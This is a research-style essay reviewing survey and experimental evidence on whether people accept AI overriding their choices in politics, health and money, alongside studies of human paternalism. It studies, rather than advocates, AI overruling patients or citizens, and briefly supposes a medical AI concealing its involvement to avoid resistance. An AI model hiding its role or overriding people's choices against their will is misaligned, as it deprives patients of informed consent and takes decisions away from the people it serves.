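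A better survey would ask the same people to choose between politicians, experts and an AI. The Collective Intelligence Project's trust rankings come closest, with only family doctors and public research institutions ranking above chatbots. This suggests that people who want to replace politicians with someone they trust would choose scientists before AI.

### Age, politics and country

Younger people are more open to AI rule nearly everywhere. Distrust of politicians doesn't explain this well, because trust in national government differs only modestly by age. Confidence in AI seems a better explanation. In the OECD survey, 24 per cent of people under 30 were not confident about any of the six expectations, compared with 41 per cent of those aged 50 and over. Familiarity with AI also differs more by age than trust does, and people who know more about AI are more optimistic about what governments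 will do with it.

Pickering and colleagues found that graduates in both Britain and Japan were slightly more opposed than other people to AI taking decisions for politicians, although British graduates were more in favour of AI that helps politicians. The confidence explanation predicts less opposition among graduates, because better educated people are more familiar with AI and expect more from governments that use it. König's result may explain the difference, if graduates are more committed to the idea that citizens should be able to challenge decisions.

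The political differences among young American voters are larger. In the detailed results from Rasmussen Reports, 55 per cent of conservatives supported giving AI control of most public policy, compared with 45 per cent of moderates and 28 per cent of liberals. Support was 57 per cent among those who strongly approved of President Trump and 24 per cent among those who strongly disapproved.

If respondents simply distrusted whoever was in office, the pattern would be reversed, because Trump was president and Republicans controlled Congress during the poll. Young conservatives may still distrust government agencies and career politicians while admiring the president, and the question opened with a complaint about both. A preference for expertise is a less likely motive, since YouGov found in December 2025 that Republicans thought common sense should drive government decisions more than expert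 analysis should.

Some of the conservative support may not reflect considered opinion. Among young voters who called religion very important in their daily lives, 48 per cent supported letting an AI determine people's rights, including rights to religious practice. That is hard to reconcile with the large majority of American adults who told Kennedy and colleagues that AI should not even advise people about their faith. Among the 86 respondents who had not finished high school, 70 per cent supported AI lawmakers, about twice the share among college graduates. Respondents who agree with whatever a pollster proposes could produce both results. Party made much less difference than ideology, with 46 per cent of Republicans and 42 per cent of Democrats in favour, so support for AI rule is not distinctly Republican.

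The conservative pattern doesn't hold in every country either. In Britain, people on the right were more supportive of AI making political decisions, but the left was in power there. In Japan, which had a conservative government, ideology made no detectable difference. König also found no clear effect of left-right ideology in Germany. Support doesn't consistently come from the side that lost an election, although it should if people wanted AI mainly to remove their opponents from power.

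Comparisons between countries also give little support to the distrust explanation. Japanese respondents trusted their government more than British ones did (3.4 and 2.9 out of 7), were less afraid of AI, and were much more willing to let it take decisions. This fits the confidence explanation, although two countries can't establish a pattern and Japanese survey respondents are known to choose answers near the middle of a scale. Across the OECD, countries with high trust in government were not consistently more or less optimistic about the government's use of AI. Norway and Britain were both among the most sceptical, though Norwegians trust their government far more than Britons do.

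Dissatisfaction with politicians is also too common to explain why some countries are so much keener on AI than others. In Pew Research Center's *Views of elected officials* (2025), people in 25 countries generally rated their elected officials fairly negatively. The highest national figure for supporting AI in parliament, 75 per cent in IE University's survey, comes from China, where surveys usually find high trust in the government, though respondents may not feel free to say they distrust it. Chinese citizens also don't choose their national legislators in competitive elections, so those who favoured replacing legislators with an AI were not giving up a vote.

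## How much paternalism do people accept from human authorities?

People who refuse to let an AI overrule them might also refuse to let a doctor, an employer or a minister do so. Suppose 80 per cent of people reject an AI that blocks unhealthy purchases, and 70 per cent reject a health official who does the same. Only ten points of the opposition would then be due to the AI, and the other 70 would be opposition to paternalism from anyone.

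Studies of human paternalism can supply this baseline, but many of them measure whether people want others restrained, not whether they accept restraint themselves.

### Labels, defaults and a day without meat

*A World-Wide Consensus on Nudging?* (Sunstein, Reisch and Rauber, 2017) reports online surveys from late 2016 in Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Japan, Russia, South Africa and South Korea. About 1,000 people in each country said whether they approved of 15 government policies. Most of the policies were nudges, which leave every option open. Sunstein co-wrote *Nudge*, the 2008 book that popularized the idea.

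Public campaigns against childhood obesity and against using a phone while driving had overwhelming support in all eight countries. Majorities in every country also approved of compulsory calorie labels and salt warnings. Opinion on defaults was more divided. Strong majorities generally approved of enrolling households with a green electricity supplier unless they opted out. But majorities in most countries rejected an opt-out charge of about €10 on air tickets to offset carbon emissions, and an opt-out €50 charity donation through the tax return. Sunstein and colleagues infer that people dislike defaults that take their money without explicit consent.

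These answers are weaker evidence about paternalism than they seem, because green electricity, carbon offsets and charity mainly benefit other people. Only one of the six policies that Sunstein and colleagues grouped as defaults was mainly for the person's own good. It required large grocery stores to display their healthiest food prominently, which is not strictly a default.

Two of the 15 policies went further than a nudge. One was a weekly meat-free day in public canteens, which removes an option, and majorities approved of it everywhere except Japan. The other was subliminal advertising in cinemas against smoking and overeating, which is meant to work without people noticing it. Majorities approved of this in several countries, including Australia, Brazil and China. Where most people objected, support was still often above 40 per cent.

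Sunstein and colleagues suggest that these minorities may mark the upper limit of support for violations of autonomy with good aims. That limit probably overstates support for overriding people's choices, because cinema-goers who had seen a subliminal advertisement could still smoke, and canteen customers could eat meat somewhere else. The stated reasons for the meat-free day also included protecting the climate, so some people may have supported it for the sake of others.

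People in China and South Korea approved of almost all 15 policies, while Japan had the lowest approval for 13 of them. An earlier survey of six European countries by Reisch and Sunstein found similarly low support in Denmark and Hungary. *Behavioral Economics and Public Opinion* reports that the researchers' database has since grown to 18 countries.

Trust in government may explain some of these differences, but it doesn't fit every country. Trust is low in Hungary but high in Denmark. South Koreans approved of nearly all the policies during two months of mass protests against their president over alleged corruption. In China, some respondents may have been afraid to disapprove, although the researchers promised them anonymity.

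A country's attitude to human paternalism may also be a poor guide to its attitude to AI. Britons viewed nudges more favourably than the Japanese did, but Pickering and colleagues found Britons much less willing to let AI make political decisions.

Most of the disagreement was within countries. Differences between countries accounted for only 2 per cent of the variation in approval of public campaigns, and 10 to 12 per cent for the other types of policy. Political views also made little difference.

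Respondents judged rules that would apply to everyone, including themselves, so their approval could reflect a wish to restrain others, a willingness to be restrained, or both. They could only approve or disapprove, so the figures don't distinguish reluctant from enthusiastic approval.

### Rejecting a plan they would have chosen

Arad and Rubinstein (2018), in *The People's Perspective on Libertarian-Paternalistic Policies*, asked students at six universities in Germany, Israel and the United States how they would respond to a nudge aimed at them. The students imagined a job in which they could save up to 8 per cent of their salary each month in an account that paid attractive interest but locked the money away for ten years.

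One group read about an arrangement that would automatically save the full 8 per cent until they cancelled it, and said whether they would join. Two other groups read that the government had made employers enrol everyone in this arrangement, and said whether they would leave. One of these two groups gave their opinion of the policy before answering, and the other afterwards.

| Country | Would join by choice | Would stay if enrolled (opinion asked first) | Would stay if enrolled (opinion asked afterwards) |
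|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 74% | 42% | 55% |
| Israel | 79% | 70% | 68% |
| United States | 78% | 60% | 65% |

Every version offered students the same savings plan and let them refuse it, but government involvement reduced participation by 19 to 32 percentage points in Germany, 13 to 18 in the United States and 9 to 11 in Israel. Some students who refused the plan would apparently have joined if the government had not chosen it for them. Even among students who said they would join by choice, 59 per cent in Germany, 42 per cent in the United States and 26 per cent in Israel disliked the government's policy.

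Benevolent AI paternalism could meet resistance even if the AI imposed exactly what people would have chosen for themselves. But the experiment may exaggerate how many people would act on their resentment. The students had to give an answer, whereas real defaults work largely because people do nothing. Arad and Rubinstein also cite a 2015 study by Loewenstein and colleagues, in which alerting people to a default did not change their behaviour.

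To find out what people dislike about nudges, Arad and Rubinstein asked students in three countries about a government policy of playing background music in workplace canteens that steers people away from unhealthy food without their awareness. Hardly any students objected to healthier eating, but between 31 and 45 per cent, depending on the country, disliked the policy. At most 6 per cent disliked putting green labels on healthy food, and majorities in all three countries preferred the labels even if they worked less well than the music.

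The main objections were that the canteen music was manipulative and that its success would encourage the government to influence more controversial choices. About half of the students who did not oppose the music had these worries too. Both objections could be stronger against a highly capable AI, which would presumably be better than music at influencing people without their noticing.

Opposition also depended on who introduced the music. When employers rather than the government introduced it, the share of students who disliked it fell from 45 to 18 per cent in Israel and from 31 to 14 per cent in the United States. It also fell in Germany, from 35 to 25 per cent, but that difference could be due to chance.

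The same method could separate opposition to AI from opposition to paternalism if researchers described one restriction to everyone and varied only whether an official or an AI imposed it. The result for employers doesn't show whether people would object more to the AI or the official. Students in Germany and Israel preferred intervention by an employer to intervention by the government, even though they thought diet was even less the employer's business. They may have minded less because an employer has less power and is easier to leave. If so, an AI with wide authority that is hard to revoke would probably meet at least as much resistance as a government.

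### Informing a mistaken person or overriding them

In *Free to Fail?* (2023), Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues tested how far Americans would go to prevent a stranger's mistake. Each participant was paired with an online worker who was about to choose between a certain $4 and a gamble with an equal chance of $10 or nothing. The worker preferred the gamble only because they had the odds wrong. The participants knew this, and the researchers carried out one in five of their decisions.

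In the first experiment, a random half of the 8,004 participants could tell the worker the true odds, and the other half could take the choice away and give the worker the $4. Either action would leave the worker with the $4, but 86 to 88 per cent of the first group were willing to inform the worker, while only 30 to 34 per cent of the second were willing to override them. It made little difference whether the worker had miscalculated the odds or received false information. Republicans behaved much like everyone else.

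This override was unusually mild because it corrected a factual error and gave the worker what they would have wanted, so nobody had to decide that the worker's goals were wrong. About two thirds of participants still refused to override the worker. But the stakes were tiny, and people might be more willing to override a stranger to prevent a death or a bankruptcy. They might also be willing to intervene once themselves without wanting an official or an AI to have permanent power to do so.

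Bartling and colleagues ran a second experiment with 6,033 people to find out why so many refused. They added a group who had to choose either the $4 or the gamble for the worker and couldn't leave the decision to them. In this group, 69.8 per cent chose the $4. Among those who could override the worker, 35.4 per cent did so. Assuming that people override only when they think the worker will be better off, the experiment gives the following estimates:

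- 35.4 per cent thought the $4 was better for the worker and would impose it.
- 34.4 per cent (69.8 − 35.4) thought the $4 was better but would not impose it.
- 30.2 per cent (100 − 69.8) thought the gamble was better for the worker.

The last group knew the worker would not want the gamble if they understood the odds. The gamble's higher average payout of $5 may have influenced some of the group. People who liked taking risks were the most likely to choose it for the worker.

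Respect for the worker's freedom explains just over half of the refusals to override (34.4 of 64.6 points). The rest came from people who disagreed about what was good for the worker. An AI with better judgement might persuade some of them, but it would not remove the objection based on the worker's freedom.

About 47 per cent of participants disagreed that the government can sometimes improve people's well-being by restricting their freedom of choice, and they were less likely than the others to override the worker.

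### Imposing one's own ideals

In the American experiment, participants knew what the worker would want if properly informed. People who restrict others' choices often don't know this and have to rely on their own idea of what is good for the other person. *What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2020) examines how people make these judgments. At a laboratory in Cologne, 303 participants decided which payments a later participant could choose from. One menu offered €15 in six months, €2 now plus €9 in six months, or €4 now plus €2 in six months.

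Participants could remove options from a later participant's menu, but those who only wanted to give advice could instead write a message or mark an option as inadvisable. Participants still removed the least patient option 33 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for the most patient one. Thirty-eight per cent of participants never removed anything. In about two thirds of the cases where participants restricted a menu, they thought the other person would be better off, and in about a quarter they thought the person would be worse off.

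Participants' restrictions tended to reflect their own ideals. Among those who restricted anyone, the most patient allowed others about €1 less in early payment than the least patient did. A common argument for such restrictions is that money available immediately tempts people into choices they will regret. But participants removed no fewer options when all the payments were a week later, which suggests that they were not trying to protect others from this temptation.

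They took some account of the other person's wishes, and were stricter with impatient people who regretted their choices than with those who were happy with them. But they tended to assume that others would choose as they did. As a result, among those who restricted others, 30 per cent of the most patient quarter underestimated how many people their restrictions would affect, compared with 9 per cent of the least patient quarter.

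Ambuehl and colleagues found a similar pattern in opinions on real policies. They asked about 400 participants in Germany about taxes in Switzerland, which the participants would not normally have to pay. Of these participants, 84 per cent supported higher tobacco taxes, 72 per cent a tax on sugary drinks and 54 per cent higher alcohol taxes. Smokers were less supportive of the tobacco tax, and frequent binge drinkers were less supportive of the alcohol tax. Participants who had restricted others more in the laboratory also tended to support such policies more. These percentages overstate support for paternalism, because a tax leaves people free to buy the product, and smoking and drinking also harm others.

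When people say that AI should stop others from making bad choices, they may likewise imagine an AI that shares their ideals. A teetotaller could support such an AI expecting it to ban alcohol, and a wine lover could support it expecting it to allow wine, but its decisions would disappoint at least one of them.

### Accepting restraint oneself

In none of these four studies did an authority impose a binding restriction on the people whose attitudes the researchers were measuring.

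| Study | Whose choices were at stake | What those people could still do | Real consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunstein and colleagues | Everyone's, including the respondent's | Ignore or opt out of most of the policies | None |
| Arad and Rubinstein (savings) | The participant's own | Leave the plan | None |
| Bartling and colleagues | A stranger's | Nothing, if the participant overrode them | Money for the stranger |
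| Ambuehl and colleagues | A stranger's | Choose from the remaining options | Money for the stranger |

The two experiments with real money measured only how willing people were to restrain others. People are probably less willing to accept the same restraint themselves. Bartling's participants knew for certain that the worker was mistaken, but people can't see their own current choice as mistaken, because they would reconsider it if they realised they had the odds wrong. People who are restrained therefore usually think the authority is wrong.

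People sometimes foresee their own mistakes and ask for restraint in advance. For example, a gambler may ask a casino to refuse them entry. This isn't paternalism, because the gambler has consented, and it is weak evidence of how they would react if the casino banned them without asking. The savings experiment suggests that consent matters, since many students were willing to bind themselves to a plan but objected when the government enrolled them in it.

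Chugunova and Luhan found that people were no less satisfied when they couldn't choose whether a human or an algorithm divided their money. That doesn't contradict the previous point, because neither the human nor the algorithm took over a decision that had belonged to the participants.

The wording of a poll can also determine which attitude it measures. A question on whether AI should be able to stop "people" from gambling away their savings encourages respondents to think of somebody else. Asking whether it should be able to freeze "your" account would better test whether they accept paternalism towards themselves.

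## Do people accept AI overriding their choices about health?

Medicine seems a promising place to look for attitudes to AI paternalism, because refusing treatment is a classic conflict between a patient's freedom and their own good. Researchers have asked patients about medical AI for years, but mostly about conflicts between AI and doctors. Their studies often merge three cases.

| Case | Invented example | Can the patient still refuse? |
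|---|---|---|
| AI replaces the doctor | An AI examines a mole and recommends removing it | Yes |
| AI overrules the doctor | A surgeon wants to operate, but the hospital follows an AI that recommends tablets | Yes, though the AI has decided what is on offer |
| AI overrules the patient | An AI has a patient injected with a drug that the patient has refused | No |

Only the third case is paternalism. In the other two, the AI only advises, because an adult who understands the risks can normally refuse treatment, whoever recommends it. When researchers report that patients oppose "autonomous" AI, they usually mean AI that acts without a doctor, not AI that overrides the patient's choices.

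### Fewer errors matter more than a doctor's involvement

The best evidence on AI replacing doctors comes from *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care* (Kühne, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2025), which analysed answers from 3,030 people in a German probability sample, collected between December 2023 and February 2024. Each person read two short descriptions of a municipal hospital that used AI to relieve its doctors, one about diagnosis and one about treatment. The AI either worked with doctors, who made the decisions, or made decisions independently and told patients itself. Its error rate, its effect on costs and how well doctors could trace and monitor its decisions also varied at random.

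Average support was slightly below the middle of a seven-point scale. The table shows how each feature changed support for AI in diagnosis. The results for treatment were very similar.

| Change to the AI | Change in support (points out of 7) |
|---|---|
| Decides independently, not with doctors | −0.41 |
| Errs less often than doctors, not equally often | +0.70 |
| Errs more often than doctors, not equally often | −0.78 |
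| Doctors can only partly trace it and monitor it occasionally, not constantly | −0.18 |
| Doctors can neither trace nor monitor it | −0.86 |
| Doubles costs over ten years, instead of leaving them the same | −0.47 |
| Halves costs over ten years, instead of leaving them the same | −0.07 (could be chance) |

Whether the AI decided alone or worked with doctors had only a small effect (0.41 points, Cohen's d of about 0.2). The difference between an AI that errs more often than doctors and one that errs less often was over three times as large, at 1.48 points. If the effects add up, people would slightly prefer an AI that decides alone and errs less often than doctors to one that works with doctors and errs as often as they do (0.70 points for fewer errors − 0.41 for deciding alone = 0.29).

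Greater accuracy would not be enough, however, if doctors also could not check the AI. The combination closest to benevolent AI paternalism is an AI that decides alone, makes fewer errors than doctors and is not monitored at all. It would score 0.57 points lower (0.70 − 0.41 − 0.86) than a fully monitored AI that works with doctors and has their error rate.

In one experiment, people who considered their health worse than average objected less to AI deciding independently. Such people are also more likely to need hospital care, so surveys of mostly healthy people may overstate how much patients would object. But the experiment included nobody over 68, so it can't show what the oldest patients think.

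Kühne and colleagues also describe a Danish experiment by Ploug and colleagues, in which about 1,000 people chose between hospitals that used AI in different ways. Their choices depended most on whether doctors were ultimately responsible for diagnosis and treatment. This doesn't necessarily contradict the German result, because ultimate responsibility covers more than taking part in each decision. People may accept an AI doing the work alone if a doctor still has to answer for it.

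Americans also seem to care about an AI's accuracy and whether a clinician oversees it. NEJM Clinician describes an experiment in which 3,000 adults imagined that an AI had diagnosed their rash, then chose which of two versions of the visit they trusted more. University of Michigan Health's *The algorithm will see you now* reports that people in what appears to be the same experiment gave the AI's performance and a clinician's involvement as the main reasons for their choice.

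### Patients who want AI used but not in charge

Maclean, Aniq and colleagues (2026), in *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, surveyed 162 outpatients who came to a London hospital network for scans between September 2023 and January 2024. Seventy-eight per cent thought AI would be useful in healthcare, 64 per cent thought it should be used and 53 per cent thought it would be safe. But only 23 per cent would trust a computer to make medical decisions, and 50 per cent would not.

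Maclean and colleagues conclude that patients strongly oppose autonomous AI decisions. Their main evidence is that 71 per cent thought doctors should be responsible when AI is used for medical decisions, while 9 per cent disagreed. But a patient could be happy for an AI to read a scan alone and still want a doctor to be liable for mistakes. Answers to the question about trusting a computer to decide are better evidence of opposition, and they were only about two to one against.

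The patients were more divided on whether AI is better than doctors. Thirty-six per cent expected it to make fewer errors, 29 per cent expected more, and the rest were neutral. Forty-eight per cent thought AI should check doctors' judgement, and 20 per cent disagreed. This is a mild form of the second case, since an AI that checks a doctor's work will sometimes contradict it. However, the question did not specify whether the doctor or the AI would have the final say.

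Some 93 per cent said it was important to be treated "as a person and not a number", and 80 per cent would not be satisfied with an AI decision that ignored their feelings. Most people would probably agree with such statements, and a patient might say the same about a brusque human surgeon. Still, the answers fit an older theory about why people resist medical AI.

### The fear of being treated as an average patient

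*Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) traces people's resistance to medical AI to "uniqueness neglect", the belief that a machine will miss what is particular to them. The experiments concern AI in place of a human provider, for problems ranging from stress to heart surgery. Participants would pay more to switch from a machine to a comparable human than to switch the other way.

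In one experiment, participants repeatedly chose between three providers that differed in price ($20 to $60), accuracy (81 to 87 per cent) and whether they were human. Whether a provider was human mattered slightly more than its accuracy, and price mattered much less. But accuracy varied by only six points, and it might easily have mattered more over a wider range. Preferences varied widely between participants. Machines scored an average of 29.8 points lower than humans, with a standard deviation of 52.2. If individual scores followed a bell curve, about 28 per cent of participants would have preferred the machine at the same price and accuracy.

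Two results supported the theory of uniqueness neglect. People who saw themselves as more unusual resisted medical AI more, and the resistance disappeared when the AI tailored care to the individual. NYU Stern's *Patients Are Resistant to Medical AI and Prefer Human Medical Providers* emphasises that it also disappeared when a doctor oversaw the AI's decisions.

Other researchers soon disputed how strong this resistance was. In three of the experiments, participants compared a human provider with an alternative that was sometimes more accurate, using a seven-point scale on which scores above 4 favored the alternative. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, pointed out that whenever the alternative was a more accurate AI, its average score was between 4.64 and 5.97. Participants preferred the more accurate AI to the human, though less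 strongly than they preferred a more accurate human to a less accurate one. In their reply, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* (2020), Longoni and colleagues agreed that better performance can outweigh the resistance and said they had never claimed otherwise.

A larger American experiment, reported in *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (Robertson, Woods and colleagues, 2023), cast doubt on the idea that more personal data would help. In early 2021, 2,675 survey respondents imagined having symptoms of leukaemia or sleep apnoea and chose between a human specialist and a clinic where an AI did all the medical analysis. After weighting to match the population, 47 per cent chose the AI clinic. Telling people that scientific studies had proved the AI more accurate than specialists multiplied their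 odds of choosing it by 1.48, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to 60 per cent.

Adding a 45-minute interview with a trained counsellor at the AI clinic multiplied the odds by 1.27. Basing the AI's advice on 36 personal measurements and attributes had no detectable effect (1.11), although it addresses uniqueness neglect more directly. People may care more about having someone listen to them than about getting advice based on their personal data, but the two effects are close enough that the difference could be chance.

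The odds of choosing the AI clinic also rose by a quarter when the family doctor recommended it to all patients and a nurse had already confirmed available appointments, an example of human authorities nudging people towards AI. But a promise that the doctor would explain the results and include them in a final opinion made no detectable difference, which surprised Robertson and colleagues. Participants may have assumed that their doctor would stay involved with or without the promise.

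Conservatives and people who considered religion important were less likely to choose the AI clinic. In the Rasmussen poll of young voters, the same two groups were unusually supportive of AI in government. The samples differed in age and the questions had little in common, but a general liking for AI can't easily explain both results.

In later work, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, also attribute resistance partly to people finding algorithms hard to understand, and partly to an illusion that they understand how doctors decide. In the German experiment, having an AI decide alone lowered people's expectations of personalised care, but a high error rate lowered them about twice as much. People who complain that a machine won't see them as individuals may therefore partly be expressing a general doubt about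 how well it works. However, the meta-analysis by Qin and colleagues found that people preferred humans for decisions that seemed to need personal attention.

People also judge medical advice differently when they don't know who wrote it. In an experiment described in Digital Health Insights' *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025), 300 people rated medical advice without knowing its source. They found the AI's advice more trustworthy and satisfying than the doctors', even when the AI was wrong. Much of the resistance is therefore to knowing that a machine is involved. An AI could avoid this resistance by concealing its role, but that would withhold a fact patients may need to give informed consent.

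Across five studies reported in the American Marketing Association's *Patients Trust AI More When the News Is Bad*, people were less willing to follow an AI that told them they didn't need medical care than one that found something wrong. This could be a problem for systems such as ChestLink, which Maclean and colleagues mention as an AI that can report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, because it gives patients only good news. The finding also suggests that an AI that refused patients a treatment they wanted could meet more resistance than one that recommended a treatment they hadn't expected to need.

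### When the AI and the doctor disagree

*Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow* (Lennartz, Dratsch and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 229 patients waiting for scans at University Hospital Cologne in the spring of 2020. The questionnaire asked whose decision should prevail if a doctor and an AI disagreed about a diagnosis. The doctor was chosen by 67 per cent and the AI by 3 per cent, while 24 per cent were undecided and 6 per cent gave no answer. The paper's summary reports 96 per cent support for the doctor, but this figure excludes patients who were undecided or did not answer. The results for treatment were similar.

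These patients rated AI slightly above doctors for planning treatment according to the latest science (3.96 vs. 3.71 out of 5), but far below them for easing their worries (2.16 vs. 4.15). Almost two thirds of the patients had previously been diagnosed with cancer. Acceptance of AI fell as the disease became more severe, though serious cases are probably where an AI that overruled doctors would matter most.

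Patients in Cologne rated AI diagnosis at 3.90 out of 5 with a doctor's supervision and 1.64 without it. That gap is far larger than the effect of letting AI decide independently in the German vignette experiment, even though the Cologne scale was shorter. One likely reason is that the Cologne patients rated both arrangements side by side, which drew attention to supervision, while each participant in the experiment saw only one arrangement for diagnosis and had several other features to consider. Asking people directly about human control may therefore exaggerate how much it affects their reactions to a real hospital.

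*American public opinion on artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Rojahn, Palu and colleagues, 2023) reports a March 2021 survey that asked 203 American adults who should make two kinds of hospital decision. After weighting, 93 per cent wanted a human rather than an algorithm to decide which emergency patients to treat first, and 88 per cent wanted a human to decide whether a patient should leave hospital. Most also thought humans were more likely than AI to make culturally biased decisions, so they evidently didn't think being less biased was enough reason to let AI decide.

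Both questions measure attitudes to AI replacing doctors. Emergency triage sets priorities between patients competing for the same care, so it isn't paternalism. A discharge decision can be paternalistic if the hospital keeps someone who wants to leave, but respondents to that question weren't told what the patient wanted. They also had to choose between a human and an algorithm, although many might have preferred a combination.

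Patients can be much keener on machines that explain a decision than on machines that make it. Rojahn and colleagues cite a study by Bickmore and colleagues in which a virtual nurse took hospital patients through their discharge instructions. More than a third preferred it to a human for this task, while 26 per cent preferred the human. Some had felt rushed or ignored by busy staff, while the virtual nurse had unlimited time for questions.

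Rojahn and colleagues also describe experiments by Juravle and colleagues in which participants received a first and a second diagnosis. Participants trusted an AI's diagnosis more when a human doctor confirmed it, but an AI's confirmation hardly changed their trust in a doctor's diagnosis. So an AI's disagreement probably wouldn't persuade many patients that their doctor was wrong.

### Treatment against the patient's will

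*Artificial Intelligence and Patient Autonomy in Obesity Treatment Decisions* (Alanzi, Alhajri and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey from Saudi Arabia that includes one of the few direct questions about AI overruling the patient. The researchers adapted an existing questionnaire about patient autonomy and surveyed 273 people with obesity and 129 doctors and dieticians, all of whom knew of or used AI assistants. The table gives average agreement with four statements, apparently on a scale from 1 to 5.

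| Statement (shortened) | Patients | Doctors and dieticians |
|---|---|---|
| If the AI and the patient cannot agree on a treatment, the AI should decide | 3.15 | 3.14 |
| The AI goes too far when it decides which treatment is best | 3.18 | 3.12 |
| The AI should respect a patient's choice of a riskier treatment | 3.02 | 2.81 |
| The patient must be informed about all the risks | 3.31 | 3.18 |

Patients agreed mildly with the paternalistic statement in the first row, and just as much with the second statement, which means nearly the opposite. If people had firm views, those who agreed that "AI knows the best" would have tended to disagree that "the patient should decide", and the two sets of answers would have had a strong negative correlation. The correlation was −0.05, practically zero. Even the patient's right to know the risks, which few people would dispute, scored barely above the middle.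 Many participants probably answered without much thought or found the adapted statements confusing, so the survey doesn't show that patients are evenly divided on whether AI should overrule them.

*Moral psychology of nursing robots*, by Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, provides clearer evidence from experiments run in Finland and online. The experiments used a story set in 2035 in which a patient refuses medication and a doctor orders a nurse to make sure the patient takes it. The nurse is either a human or an advanced robot, and either medicates the patient by force or respects the refusal. Participants rated the nurse's decision on a moral scale from 1 to 7.

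In the first of these experiments, with 135 visitors to a Finnish library, the robot and the human scored about the same when they respected the patient's refusal. Participants disapproved of forced treatment by either one, but the robot scored about one point lower than the human. Most research on paternalism lacks this comparison, in which the act is the same and only who carries it out differs.

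Laakasuo and colleagues then tested whether people simply considered the robot incompetent. In an online experiment with 981 participants, some read that the nurse was very precise and praised by colleagues, while others read that the nurse constantly made mistakes. The robot that used force still scored lower than the human, by 0.58 points when both were competent and 0.68 when both were incompetent. Competence improved both nurses' ratings but narrowed the gap only slightly. The pattern also held in later experiments, whether or not the patient died afterwards and whether a human or an AI doctor gave the order.

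The story made paternalism hard to accept, however. The medication was beneficial but not absolutely necessary, and the nurse knew this, so participants could easily think that force was wrong on medical grounds alone. They might have accepted force more readily if the patient would have died without the drug. A robot holding a patient down is also more frightening than software that changes a prescription. Finally, participants were judging a stranger's treatment, not their own.

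*Ethics 4.0* (2023), a related experiment on human and robot carers, produced results more favourable to paternalism. Participants saw the carer who respected a patient's autonomy as warmer, but as less competent and less trustworthy than the carer who decided for the patient's good. Onlookers, at least, might therefore still trust an AI that overrides people's choices, even if it seems cold.

Whether people accept force may also depend on whether the patient can make the decision. Laakasuo and colleagues cite work by Vanderelst and Willems, who found that people generally thought it unacceptable for a care robot to violate a patient's autonomy. But the ratings varied with the robot's action, from repeating a request to giving medicine by force, and with the patient's condition, from mild vision problems to acute schizophrenia. People who approve of force only when illness prevents the patient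 from understanding the choice support soft rather than hard paternalism.

The prospect is closer for older people. Before the experiments, an anthropologist on the team interviewed 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97, about nursing robots. Many worried about their autonomy and about whether they could trust a robot. An 85-year-old man said he would rather trust another person, "a mammal like me".

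### Insulin pumps, diet robots and consent

People who wear an automated insulin system have delegated only the choice of dose. To learn whether wearers would accept an override, researchers would have to ask them about a pump they could not switch off.

An app that blocks food deliveries after midnight would test attitudes to paternalism only if someone else, such as a health insurer, had installed it without asking the user.

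A reader poll on the robotics website Robohub presented two stories close to this situation. In one, Jack, an overeater who can't move his right side after a stroke, tells his care robot to bring him junk food against his doctor's advice. The other was about an alcoholic. Across 325 responses, views on what the robot should do depended significantly on who owned it. Readers of a robotics site aren't typical of the public, but the result suggests that people consider whose instructions a device should follow as well as what is good for the patient.

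Without better evidence on the third case, we can use support in the first as a rough upper limit. People who don't want an AI as their doctor would presumably object even more to compulsory treatment by one. In the American vignette experiment, 47 per cent chose the AI clinic, but they were free to ignore its diagnosis. The share who would accept compulsory treatment from the same clinic is probably much lower.

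This reasoning is weaker when a doctor and an AI act together. A patient who accepts that a psychiatrist may sometimes order treatment against their will might also accept such an order when it follows an AI's recommendation. The German experiment suggests that people are fairly comfortable with AI that works with doctors, so AI may gain power over patients most easily when a human signs the order.

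Some patients may also go along with AI decisions they don't approve of. For *Exploring Patient Participation in AI-Supported Health Care*, Arbelaez Ossa, Rost and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 patients at a hospital in Basel and 21 professionals who work with medical AI. Patients often saw AI as unavoidable and too complicated for them to influence, and some planned to rely on their doctors. The researchers warn that this could make patients passive recipients of care. Such patients might not object if an AI overruled them, and a hospital could mistake their resignation for consent.

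## Do people accept AI overriding their choices about money?

Money looks easier to hand over to AI than health, because investors can measure returns and many already pay someone else to manage their savings. Researchers have run several experiments, some with real payouts, on whether people will let an algorithm invest for them. Most of this research is about delegation, since investors who choose an algorithm have consented to it. There is much less evidence on whether people accept AI that stops them from spending or investing as they wish.

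### Concern about returns and dislike of algorithms

Someone who won't let an algorithm invest their savings may expect it to earn less, dislike algorithms, or dislike letting anyone else decide. Researchers can separate these motives by letting people choose between investing for themselves, using a human manager and using an algorithm. Suppose an investor expects to earn 3 per cent a year alone, 5 per cent with the human and 6 per cent with the algorithm, all at the same risk. An investor who cares only about returns will choose the algorithm. One who chooses the human gives up a percentage point to avoid the algorithm. One who invests alone turns down a better return from both, which suggests a reluctance to delegate to anyone. If the investor expected 5 per cent from both the human and the algorithm, returns couldn't explain a preference for the human.

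Most experiments offer only two of these options. *Robo-investment aversion* (Niszczota and Kaszás, 2020) compared humans with algorithms in five experiments with 3,828 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. In the first three, participants imagined that either a fund manager or an algorithm could decide which companies to exclude from their pension or mutual fund, for example on moral grounds, and rated how acceptable this was from 1 to 5. The algorithm scored lower every time, by 0.31 to 0.90 points (Cohen's d from −0.25 to −0.81).

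These ratings have little to do with returns. In the first experiment, telling half the participants that the exclusions might slightly reduce their returns made no detectable difference. Moral doubts about machines can't fully explain the ratings either, because in the second experiment the gap was larger for ordinary companies than for controversial ones. Excluding a tobacco company for moral reasons isn't paternalism, because it isn't done for the saver's own good.

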